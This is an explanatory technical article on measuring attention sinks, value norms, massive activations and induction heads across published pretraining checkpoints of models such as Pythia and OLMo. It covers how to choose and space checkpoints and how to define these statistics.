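# Tracking attention and activation statistics across pretraining checkpoints

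## Attention, value vectors and the residual stream: what is being tracked

A checkpoint is a copy of a neural network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, saved during training. Some developers of language models publish many checkpoints alongside the finished model. Researchers can run the same text through each copy, record how the tokens attend to one another and how large the internal vectors are, and plot these measurements against training time. The curves show when a model acquired attention sinks, massive activations, induction heads and other structures that earlier work had found in finished models.

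Very large activations make it harder to run a model in low-precision arithmetic, and discarding a sink token from memory can ruin a model's predictions on long texts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also gives a safety reason to watch models form, because some abilities appear abruptly during training and an unwanted one might too.

### Steps, tokens and checkpoints

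A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, its only task is to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. It makes this prediction at every position in the text at once. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

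In each training step, the software reads a batch of texts, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The usual measure of how far training has gone is the token count, which is the number of steps times the number of tokens in a batch. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) lists steps and token counts for three open models. In Pythia 1B, which has about a billion weights, step 1 corresponds to about 2.1 million tokens and the last step, 143,000, to about 300 billion. The same step number can correspond to different token counts in different models. Step 5,000 is 10 billion tokens in OLMo 1B but 20 billion in OLMoE 1B-7B, because OLMoE's batches were twice as large.

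### Inside one attention head

All these models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Whatever a block adds stays there unless a later block adds its negative.

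An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three learned matrices. To update a given token, the head then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself, and divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension. These scores are the attention logits.
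2. Softmax turns the logits into attention weights: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. The head multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and sums the results.
4. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps the sum to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds it there.

In this example, a head updates "sat" in "The cat sat", with two-entry value vectors and the identity as its output matrix. The logits and values below are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them and rounded.

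| Token | Logit | *e* to that power | Attention weight | Value vector | Value norm | Weight × norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 5 | 148.4 | 0.976 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| cat | 1 | 2.7 | 0.018 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.09 |
| sat | 0 | 1.0 | 0.007 | (4, −3) | 5 | 0.03 |

The value norm is the length of the value vector. "The" receives almost 98% of the attention but contributes less to the output than "cat", which receives under 2%. The weighted sum is about (0.11, 0.09). Its length is 0.14, compared with 5 for an ordinary value vector, so the head adds almost nothing.

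*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the attention weight alone, because the weight is only one of that vector's two factors. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that use certain tokens as a default "resting position" when no earlier token matches.

Two changes to the example show how such a position affects the head's output. If the logits for "The" and "cat" swap, as they might in another sentence, the same head writes a vector of length 4.9. Its output was small in the first case because of where it attended, which can change from one token to the next. If "The" is deleted instead and the other logits stay the same, the weights must still add up to 1, so "cat" now gets 0.73 and "sat" 0.27. The output grows more than twentyfold, from 0.14 to 3.9, even though the deleted token contributed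 almost nothing, because softmax shifts its weight to tokens with ordinary values.

Conversely, when a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small output implies that the token's value vector is also small. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) proves a bound for a token that receives at least 1 − ε of a head's attention. If the head's output has norm at most δ and every value vector has norm at most V, the token's value norm is at most (δ + εV) / (1 − ε). The token's contribution equals the output minus the other tokens' contributions, which have a combined norm of at most εV and so are too small to cancel a large value vector. In the example, the bound is 0.27 and the actual value norm is 0.05.

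Published value norms differ in what they measure. Some researchers measure the value vector before applying the output matrix and others after, and the matrix can change the vector's length. They also use different formulas for length. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) sums the absolute values of the entries, which gives 7 for the vector (3, 4), while its Euclidean length is 5.

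### Normalization keeps direction and drops length

In most current language models, each block takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input, and normalization leaves the stream itself unchanged. This arrangement is called pre-norm. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of entries (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*), then applies a learned scale to each entry. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift (*Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, 2026).

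RMSNorm maps both (3, 4) and (300, 400) to (0.85, 1.13), so the next block receives the same input for both. A vector's length therefore has no direct effect on what the block computes.

Growth in a single entry changes the vector's direction as well as its length. For example, a stream of four entries, (1, 1, −2, 1), normalizes to about (0.76, 0.76, −1.51, 0.76). If the first entry rises to 1,000, the normalized vector becomes (2.000, 0.002, −0.004, 0.002), with every other entry close to zero. A further rise to 2,000 changes almost nothing, because the first entry stays at 2.000 and the others only halve. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) say in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that an entry can grow very large without much altering the next block's computation. This is true of an entry that already dominates its vector, but while an entry is becoming dominant, its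 growth erases most of what distinguished that token from others.

A long stream vector is also harder for later blocks to rotate. Adding an output of length 5 at right angles rotates a stream vector of length 10 by about 27 degrees and one of length 1,000 by about 0.3 degrees.

Pre-norm explains how one token can have the longest vector in the residual stream and the shortest value vector in a head. Leaving aside the learned scale, it rescales every token's residual vector to length √d before the value matrix multiplies it. The value vector's length then depends only on the residual vector's direction, and the matrix can map one particular direction to nearly zero.

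### Sinks, drains and massive activations

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, group three phenomena that tend to occur together on the same few tokens.

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of the text's content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and traced the effect to softmax. The attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the leftover weight has to go to some token. The sink is usually the first token, because it is the only one that all other tokens can attend to, but full stops and line breaks can also be sinks. A common measure of a sink's strength is the average attention weight that the other tokens give it. An even split across 100 tokens would give each one 0.01, so an average of 0.5 is extreme.

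The second is value drain, in which the sink token's value norm is far below that of other tokens in heads with a sink. In the worked example, it is a hundredth of theirs. A sink can also occur without value drain. Fesser and colleagues, working on image models, distinguish a sink with a near-zero value, which lets a head do nothing, from one with an ordinary value, which adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to it. The two look identical in a plot of attention weights, so a study of sinks needs to measure value norms too.

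The third phenomenon appears in the residual stream, and researchers describe it in two ways. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single entry whose absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median entry. A residual peak occurs when the token's whole vector is unusually long. One massive entry can produce a peak. For example, a vector of 4,096 entries, each of size 0.2, has length 12.8, and changing one entry to 2,000 increases the length to about 2,000. But 4,096 entries of size 31 would give nearly the same length without any entry standing out, so a peak alone does not establish a massive activation.

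The fixed threshold of 100 also works poorly for small models, where McClendon and colleagues note the same pattern at lower values. They instead take the largest entry at the sink token, in the layer where that entry is furthest above the median. Across checkpoints, a fixed cutoff could date a massive activation to the point where a smooth curve happened to cross 100.

### Heads that find and copy earlier tokens

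Other heads have a recognisable function when they are not attending mostly to a sink. Researchers describe three of them with the pattern A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens and the text breaks off after the second A. Because B followed A earlier, B is a good guess for the next token.

A *previous-token head* attends from each token to the one just before it. When token B follows token A, the head copies information about A into B's residual stream.

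An *induction head*, in a later layer, uses that record. At the second A, its query matches keys that encode A as the preceding token, so the head attends to B and raises the model's probability of predicting B. This mechanism needs at least two layers because one head must write what the other reads. According to Elhage and colleagues, the head attends to the first token and does nothing when there is no earlier A. The same head can therefore be an induction head on one text and show an attention sink on another.

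A *duplicate-token head* attends from the second occurrence of a token to the first. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes these heads as signalling that a token has already appeared, and where.

Researchers usually test for induction heads on random tokens, where knowledge of language cannot help. Olsson and colleagues require that, on a repeated random sequence, an induction head attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and that its output make that token more likely. Attention weights can establish only the first requirement, so a test based on attention alone would also pass a head that attends to the right token without making it more likely.

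### Removing a component

Ablation tests whether the model's behaviour depends on a head or an activation by removing its output and measuring how predictions change. The simplest form, zero ablation, replaces the output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary choice. If a head adds the same vector to every token, later layers may rely on that constant, and zeroing the head removes both the constant and any information that varies between texts. They prefer mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference texts and so removes only the varying part.

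The effect of removing an attention head depends on what remains in the model. If two heads perform the same function, removing one may change little, even if that function is essential.

### What the finished model cannot show

A finished model contains only its final weights, which different training histories could have produced. Suppose a researcher finds a token with a strong attention sink, a drained value vector and a massive activation. These measurements fit three histories. The sink may have formed first, with the value vector shrinking once the token was receiving attention it did not need. The value vector may have shrunk first, making the token a harmless place for attention to go. Or the two may have developed together, with each step in one favouring the next step in the other.

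Ablation shows which mechanisms depend on each other at the end of training, but not how those dependencies developed. A mechanism that now relies on a massive activation may have worked without one earlier. The wiring sometimes constrains the order of development. For example, an induction head that reads a previous-token head's output cannot work before that output exists. No such constraint links a sink to a drain, so determining how they developed requires measurements during training, like those Guo, Pai and colleagues made on OLMo-7B.

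Analyzing only the final weights can also miss a mechanism entirely. A head that was an induction head early in training and later became a sink shows only its second role at the end. Xu screened every head again at each checkpoint to catch such changes.

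## Choosing a model with published checkpoints, and which checkpoints to use

Researchers can follow a mechanism through training only if the developer published the intermediate weights. Most developers publish only the finished model, and those who also publish intermediate checkpoints differ in how early the first one comes and how far apart they are.

### What each kind of release allows

Some models are available only through a company's interface, which returns text and at most some token probabilities, so nobody outside the company can read their attention weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama and record its attention weights and value norms, but only as they stood when training ended. Guo and colleagues analysed a finished Llama 2 model, but used OLMo-7B to study training because Llama has no public intermediate checkpoints. OLMo-7B comes from the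 Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute that describes its models as fully open. Heineman (2026) says in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* that this includes the weights, intermediate checkpoints, all the training data, the recipe, the code and the documentation.

The checkpoints alone are enough to find when a mechanism formed or to trace a head back through training. Heads keep the same index throughout training, so head 3 of layer 5 in the finished model is head 3 of layer 5 at step 1,000 after further weight updates. If it ends up as an induction head, running the earlier checkpoints shows what it attended to before that.

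If the order of the training data is public too, a researcher can look up which text the model was trained on just before a change. This is possible with Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. According to EleutherAI, item *j* of the batch at step *k* is entry 1,024*k* + *j* of the dataset, counting from zero. The updates between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 therefore used entries 524,288 to 1,023,999. If an attention head changed between those checkpoints, a researcher could count how many of these about half a million sequences contain repeated phrases, but could not attribute the change to any single text.

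Such a count gives only a correlation. To test whether the data caused a change, a researcher can restart training from a checkpoint and alter the data. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training for some models, and the last 21% in one case, with most pronouns made feminine. Gender bias fell on the benchmark they were targeting. In an experiment described in Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025), Hoyeon Chang and colleagues restarted OLMo from early, middle and late checkpoints and inserted new facts roughly every 100 steps, leaving the rest of each batch unchanged. The model's confidence in a fact jumped after each insertion and then faded. Neither experiment measured attention, but the same design could test whether more repetition in the data makes induction heads form sooner.

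Resuming a training run exactly from a checkpoint requires the optimizer state as well as the weights. These models were trained with Adam, an optimizer that computes each weight update from running averages of past gradients. Without the saved averages, Adam restarts them from zero, and the first updates differ from the original ones even on the same data. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* includes the optimizer state for all 154 saves of that model. Pythia Paths, an unofficial set of notes on the suite, says that having these files does not guarantee an exact continuation, which has to be confirmed by replaying a step and getting the same weights.

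### The public suites

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia because earlier model families had too few checkpoints. By their count, the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family had 30 for GPT-Neo, eight for BLOOM, two for OPT and one for GPT-2. Every Pythia model has 154: step 0, the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. EleutherAI trained each of the suite's eight model sizes once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed.

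| Suite | Sizes | Public saves | Tokens in main stage | Data order and optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70M to 12B | Steps 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512, then every 1,000 | 300 billion | Both public |
| OLMo, July 2024 | 1B, 7B | Every 1,000 steps | 3.05 trillion (1B), 2.75 trillion (7B) | Data public; neither order nor optimizer state on the model card |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 1B: step 0, then every 10,000 early on; 7B: step 1,000 or earlier | 4 to 6 trillion | As for OLMo |
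| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 7B: steps 0, 1,000, 2,000 and onwards | 5.93 trillion (7B), 5.50 trillion (32B) | As for OLMo |
| Olmo Hybrid (2026) | 7B | Separate series for each of three stages | 5.50 trillion | As for OLMo |
| open-sci-ref 0.01 (2025) | 0.13B to 1.7B | All intermediate saves | 50 billion, 300 billion or 1 trillion | Logs and training code public |

Pythia is the only suite in the table with a documented series of saves in the first billion tokens, which matters more than benchmark scores when studying a mechanism that forms early. Its models are old, though, and were not built to perform well. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) reports averages across nine benchmarks of 56.4 for Pythia 1B and 65.0 for the July 2024 version of OLMo 1B; random guessing would average 36.1. A study of abilities that small, lightly trained models lack would need one of Ai2's longer runs.

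A researcher could compare Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3 7B to see whether attention sinks still form at the usual strength when only some layers use attention. The two designs are close, but Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)* explains that three out of every four layers in Olmo Hybrid use gated DeltaNet heads instead of attention. These heads carry a running summary of the text forward and do not assign attention weights to individual tokens, so only eight of the 32 layers have attention weights to track. Ai2 also changed the data mix and the learning-rate schedule, so differences between the models can't be attributed to the architecture alone.

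For questions about data, LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* offers models at four sizes and, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025), covers eight training datasets. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) made a smaller comparison of this kind with two 7B models from the LLM360 project, Amber, which was trained mostly on natural language, and Crystal, which was trained on much more code. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1B and 4B parameters to compare pretraining with later stages of training. These models are better suited to comparing whole runs than to finding when a change happens within one.

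Two model suites differ in several ways at once. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward blocks of a layer take the same input and run in parallel, whereas in OLMo the feed-forward block runs second and its input includes attention's output. If massive activations formed differently in the two suites, this difference could be the cause, as could the data or the batch size. Comparisons between Pythia sizes are better controlled because all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. However, the learning rate ranges from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest, and Pythia Paths reports that the two largest models started from a different kind of random initialization.

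Published data order can also be wrong. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested whether models show statistical traces of their training data order. Pythia-2.8B-deduped showed no detectable trace of the deduplicated order, but it did show a trace of the standard Pile's order (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). Looking up this model's batches in the deduplicated dataset would therefore probably return text that the model wasn't trained on at that step.

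A released model may not be the last checkpoint of a single training run. Ai2 made the final OLMo 2 7B, 13B and 32B models by merging several runs, so researchers should check how a released model was made before using it as the last point on a curve across checkpoints.

### Converting steps to tokens

Every Pythia batch holds 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens, so its steps convert to token counts as follows:

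| Pythia step | Tokens read |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 134 million |
| 512 | 1.07 billion |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion |

OLMo 2 checkpoint names include the token count, as in "stage1-step140000-tokens294B" from Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B*. The names in Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* include only the stage and step, so users have to calculate the token count themselves.

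Olmo 3's step count restarts at each stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints up to step 1,413,814 in stage 1, 47,600 in stage 2 and 11,921 in stage 3. Ai2's token totals for the stages are 5.93 trillion, 100 billion and 50 billion. These figures imply about 4.2 million tokens per step in stages 1 and 3 but 2.1 million in stage 2, so step 10,000 of stage 2 falls at about 5.93 trillion plus 21 billion tokens. A plot against cumulative steps would make stage 2 look twice as long, relative to the other stages, as it was in tokens.

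Step labels can be misleading within one model family too. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card says that an early release, now called v0, used batches of 4 million tokens for three of the model sizes. According to Pythia Paths, EleutherAI doubled the step labels of those runs so that the same label would correspond to the same number of training tokens at every size. A checkpoint labelled step 1,000 from one of those runs was therefore saved after only 500 updates.

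A comparison between suites should report both steps and tokens, because a mechanism might depend on the number of updates, the amount of text or both. By 20 billion tokens, for example, OLMoE has had 5,000 updates and Pythia about 9,500.

### Placing the checkpoints

The set of checkpoints measured, called the grid, determines how precisely a study can tell when a change occurred. If a mechanism is absent at one measured checkpoint and present at the next, it formed between them, and that span is its formation interval. If the step count doubles from each measured checkpoint to the next, early changes get narrow intervals and late changes get wide ones. This spacing suits training because models usually change fastest at the start.

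Pythia's saves double in step number from step 1 to step 512, then come every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onwards. The gaps are proportionally widest at the beginning, where each save up to step 2,000 comes at roughly twice the step of the one before. After step 10,000, neighbouring saves are never more than 10% apart. Most studies measure only some of these saves. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 32, with 20 before step 10,000, four between steps 14,000 and 34,000, and eight from step 47,000 to the end. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used 27, including all the early powers of two, but skipped from step 3,000 to step 13,000. It could only place a mechanism that formed in that gap within an interval of 21 billion tokens, although Pythia has nine more saves there.

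Measuring in two passes avoids most of this loss. If a first pass on a doubling grid finds a head inactive at step 16,000 and active at step 32,000, the researcher can measure step 24,000 next and keep halving the interval that contains the change. Four extra measurements narrow the interval from 16,000 steps to 1,000, which is the spacing between Pythia's checkpoints in that range. This method assumes that the head switches on once and stays on. If the head could switch off again, the researcher would need to measure every checkpoint in the interval to detect that.

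For a first pass, *LensLapse* (2026), a browser-based tool, lets users explore checkpoints of small Pythia models without a GPU. It shows what the model would predict if it stopped at each layer, which can indicate where more detailed measurement is worthwhile. Its live mode covers 20 checkpoints each for the 14M and 70M models.

Some measurements need evenly spaced checkpoints. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested whether changes in the weights over the previous five checkpoints predict changes over the next five. They used Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, because if the step count doubled between checkpoints, each change would cover twice as much training as the one before.

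Any grid also needs a few checkpoints close together to show how much a statistic varies from save to save. Heineman calls this variation noise in benchmark scores and estimates it from the last saves of a run. The same check works for attention. If a head's sink strength moves by 0.05 between adjacent saves with no trend, a difference of 0.05 between two distant saves is not evidence of a change. Having nearby checkpoints also helps when a file is faulty. *Reader--Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) used step 65,000 of Pythia-2.8B because the file labelled step 64,000 held the final weights.

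### Warm-up, decay and changes of data

Training conditions also change at planned points, and a grid should include checkpoints from before and after each change. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, usually rises from near zero during a warm-up period, reaches a peak and then falls. A statistic may change slowly during warm-up because the steps are small, and it may settle at the end for the same reason. Pythia's learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak by the last step, so a curve that flattens near step 143,000 could be flattening because the mechanism has finished forming or only because the updates are smaller.

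The 7B model that Guo and colleagues studied had a warm-up of 2,500 steps, according to Ai2's card for the July 2024 models. Guo and colleagues measured every 500 steps up to step 10,000, so five of their checkpoints fall in warm-up and another 15 cover the period just after it. Their later checkpoints were at steps 25,000 and 50,000 and then every 50,000 steps up to 449,000. These checkpoints can show whether a sink grew during warm-up or only once the learning rate had peaked, but changes after step 50,000 can be dated only to within 50,000 steps, or about 200 billion tokens.

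After 2 trillion tokens, Ai2 trained that model on a higher-quality data mix for another 50 billion tokens while steadily lowering the learning rate to zero. If an attention pattern shifted during this stage, you could not tell from the checkpoints alone whether the new data or the falling learning rate caused it. To find out, you would have to restart training from the end of the first stage and change only one of the two.

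Other suites have boundaries too. The deduplicated Pile contains about 207 billion tokens, so the deduplicated Pythia models began a second pass through it at around step 98,700. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) puts the stage changes in SmolLM3, a 3B model, at about 3.46 million and 4.22 million steps. For Olmo 3, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used five checkpoints from the last 4,000 steps of stage 1, then the next from 1,000 steps into stage 2. The five earlier checkpoints show the ordinary variation, so a jump after the boundary would stand out.

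### Filling gaps by retraining

When the published checkpoints are too far apart, a researcher can retrain the model and save more often. The official OLMo 2 1B repository has early checkpoints only at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, which are 21 billion tokens apart. Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training* has checkpoints from a second run, which started from the official step 0 and was saved every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps, or about 78 billion tokens. Ai2 warns that the two runs are not identical, because large training runs on many processors do not repeat exactly. Both repositories include steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so a researcher can compare the same head in both runs at those steps before relying on the checkpoints in between.

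Two training runs that start from identical weights soon diverge. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a personal write-up, reports retraining the deduplicated Pythia 70M from its published step 0 checkpoint and comparing all the weights with the official checkpoints. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction, was 0.9999 at step 128, 0.990 at step 512 and 0.933 at step 1,000. Rounding is a likely cause. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so splitting a batch differently across processors slightly changes the sum, and the differences build up. Training on the standard Pile instead of the deduplicated version lowered the similarity at step 1,000 only slightly more, to 0.922. Overall weight similarity is therefore a weak test of whether a rerun has reproduced the original, and comparing the statistic under study at the shared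 checkpoints is a more direct one.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, retrained Pythia 160M to examine a short dip in its performance on the indirect object task. In this task, a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to ..." and should predict "Mary". Early in training, Pythia 160M does worse than chance. The official checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 were too far apart to show the course of the dip. The new run has checkpoints every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 up to step 10,000. In this run, the dip reaches its lowest point at step 2,850.

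Dahiya and Blondin checked the new run by comparing its loss on unseen Pile text with the official model's. From step 2,000 onwards, the losses differed by at most 0.056, which means the probabilities the two models typically gave the correct token differed by about 6%. At step 1,000 the gap was 0.287, or about 33%. The low point falls in the range where the runs match well. A low point near step 1,000 would describe only the new run, since the official model was at a noticeably different stage at that step.

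Two models can have the same loss even if the same heads do different things. Dahiya and Blondin trained from new random weights, so an induction head in their model may have its counterpart at a different position in the official one. Their checkpoints can show how long a transition takes, but not the missing history of a particular official head. Ai2's rerun is better suited to recovering that history because it started from the official weights, though its resemblance to the official run still needs to be checked at the checkpoints they share.

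### Storage, computing time and model size

Storage is usually the main constraint on measuring published checkpoints. Pythia 1.4B has 1,414,647,808 weights, which take up 2.83 gigabytes at two bytes each, so all 154 checkpoints need 436 gigabytes and a subset of 30 needs 85 gigabytes. The full series for the 12B model takes about 3.6 terabytes. Files for restarting training are several times larger because they also contain Adam's two running averages, which add eight bytes per weight if stored at four bytes each. Looking up the training batches also requires the dataset, which Pythia Paths puts at hundreds of gigabytes.

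Computing time is modest by comparison. Running 100 texts of 2,048 tokens through every Pythia checkpoint processes about 32 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the model read in training, and doesn't require updating weights. According to Pythia Paths, a laptop can handle a few checkpoints of the smallest models. Researchers can also save disk space by deleting each checkpoint after measuring it, but they will have to download it again if they later want a different statistic.

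The public models are limited in size, however much storage a study has. The largest in the table have 32 billion weights, while the strongest commercial models used far more computing power in training and have no published checkpoints. This matters because some effects depend on size. Biderman and colleagues found that, after step 65,000, Pythia models with 2.8 billion or more weights began to do better on questions whose key terms were common in the training data. The smaller models showed little sign of this at any point in training, so a study limited to them would have missed it.

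## Measuring attention and value norms through a training run

At each checkpoint, a single layer with 32 heads produces 66,560 attention weights for a 64-token input, since each token attends to itself and to every earlier token. Any plot against training time therefore shows a summary of these weights, and different summaries can give curves with different shapes.

### Attention mass

In the formulas below, a query is the token doing the attending, and *A*(*i*, *j*) is the share of query *i*'s attention that goes to token *j* in a text of *n* tokens. The attention mass on token *j* is the average of these shares. Researchers calculate it in two ways:

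- over all the queries: *m*(*j*) = [*A*(*j*, *j*) + *A*(*j*+1, *j*) + … + *A*(*n*, *j*)] / *n*
- over only the queries that can see token *j*: *α*(*j*) = the same sum / (*n* − *j* + 1)

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) uses the first formula, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the second. They give the same result for the first token, because every token can attend to it, but differ for later tokens. If the last of 64 tokens gives all its attention to itself, its mass is 1/64, or 0.016, by the first formula and 1 by the second, so the first formula makes late sinks look weak. The second can depend on very few queries, and its values across a text's tokens don't add up to 1, as they do with the first.

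Neither average shows how attention varies between queries. A mass of 0.5 could mean that every query puts half its attention on the first token, or that half the queries put all their attention there and the rest put none. An induction head can produce the second pattern on ordinary text because it attends to the first token whenever there is no earlier match.

### Sink rate

To describe a whole model with one number, Gu and colleagues count heads:

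sink rate at position *k* = (number of heads with *α*(*k*) > *ε*) / (number of heads in the model)

They set the threshold *ε* at 0.3 because this value was strict without making the result depend too heavily on the length of the text. They say there is no principled way to find the best value.

In the sink rate, a head at 0.31 counts as much as one at 0.99, and a head that climbs from 0.05 to 0.29 doesn't count at all. If many heads strengthen slowly at the same pace, they cross the threshold at about the same time, and the sink rate jumps even though no head changed suddenly. Plotting the average mass next to the sink rate would show this.

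The right threshold also depends on the text. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cutoff that selects 15% of the heads in an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B by their attention to the first token. The cutoff was 0.077 on exam questions (MMLU) and 0.265 on questions about everyday physics (PIQA).

A sink rate measured only on the first token misses sinks at other positions. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B tended to use the second token as its sink, while Llama 2 7B split the attention between two tokens. It is safer to calculate the attention mass on every position before deciding which ones to track.

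Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, object that an average over all layers can conceal where a change happened. Their version leaves out the first *s* layers:

sink rate from layer *s* = the average, over layers *s* to the last, of the share of heads above the threshold

Removing the special start token that normally precedes the text lowered the ordinary sink rate in Llama 3.2 1B from 90.3% to 79.5%. With the first two layers left out, the rate fell only from 91.5% to 90.9%, so almost all of the loss was in those two layers. In Mistral 7B, removing the token lowered the rate from 87% to 2%, and leaving out early layers made no difference.

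The number of layers skipped changes the percentage of sink heads, so it should stay the same for every checkpoint. In Pythia 1B, Xu found no sink heads in the first four layers at any point in training. At step 10,000, 38 of the model's 128 heads were sinks, or 30%. Leaving out those four layers raises the figure to 38 of 96, or 40%, without any head changing. Xu counts a head as a sink if the first token gets at least 30 times the baseline attention, which is roughly a tenth of the total when a query can see 256 tokens. This criterion is looser than Gu and colleagues', so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

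### The logit gap

Attention weights cannot rise above 1, so they stop being informative once a sink is strong. The logits behind them have no such ceiling. Softmax depends only on differences between logits (adding 3 to all of a query's logits leaves its weights unchanged), so Guo and colleagues track a difference:

logit gap = the average over queries of (logit on the sink − mean logit on the other tokens)

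If the other tokens all have equal logits, the gap determines the sink's weight:

| Logit gap | Sink's weight, 8 visible tokens | Sink's weight, 64 visible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

A rise in the gap from 6 to 8 barely changes the attention weights on a short text, but on the longer text it increases the sink's share of attention from 86% to 98%. A sink that seems to have stopped growing on a short prompt may still be growing on longer ones.

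The gap also has a weakness, because it uses the mean of the other logits and softmax depends mostly on the largest. Suppose a query sees eight tokens, the sink has a logit of 4, one other token has 6 and the remaining six have 0. The gap is 3.1, which would give the sink a weight of 77% if the other logits were equal. Its actual weight is 12%, because the token with a logit of 6 takes most of the attention. A study that reports the gap should report the weights too.

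### Value norms with and without the output matrix

Gu and colleagues measure a token's value norm before applying the head's output matrix, while Guo and colleagues measure it afterwards, reasoning that the transformed value is what the head adds to the residual stream.

Whether value norms are measured before or after the output matrix matters more when comparing checkpoints than when studying a single finished model. If training doubled a head's value vectors and halved its output matrix, the head would write the same vectors, but the norm measured before the output matrix would double. A fall in that norm during training could likewise come from a shift in scale between the value and output matrices, with no change in what the head does. Measuring after the output matrix avoids this problem, as does dividing the sink's norm by the average norm of the other tokens, since a change of scale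 affects both equally.

Even the ratio can depend on whether it is measured before or after the output matrix, because the matrix may shrink some directions more than others. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5, but an output matrix that set the first entry to zero would leave lengths of 4 and 3.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues prefer to measure before the output matrix, because the matrix also mixes the heads, and two heads' contributions can cancel. They tested both versions on three finished models by removing the heads with the smallest outputs. While keeping exam accuracy within 1% of the original, they could remove an average of 8.6% of heads using the norm before the matrix and 8.3% using the norm after it. The choice therefore seems to matter little for finding inactive heads in a finished model, but the scale could still shift between checkpoints.

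Raw norms should not be averaged across layers, because the average would mostly reflect the layers with large norms. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that in Llama 3.2 3B, a value norm of 1.0 could be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

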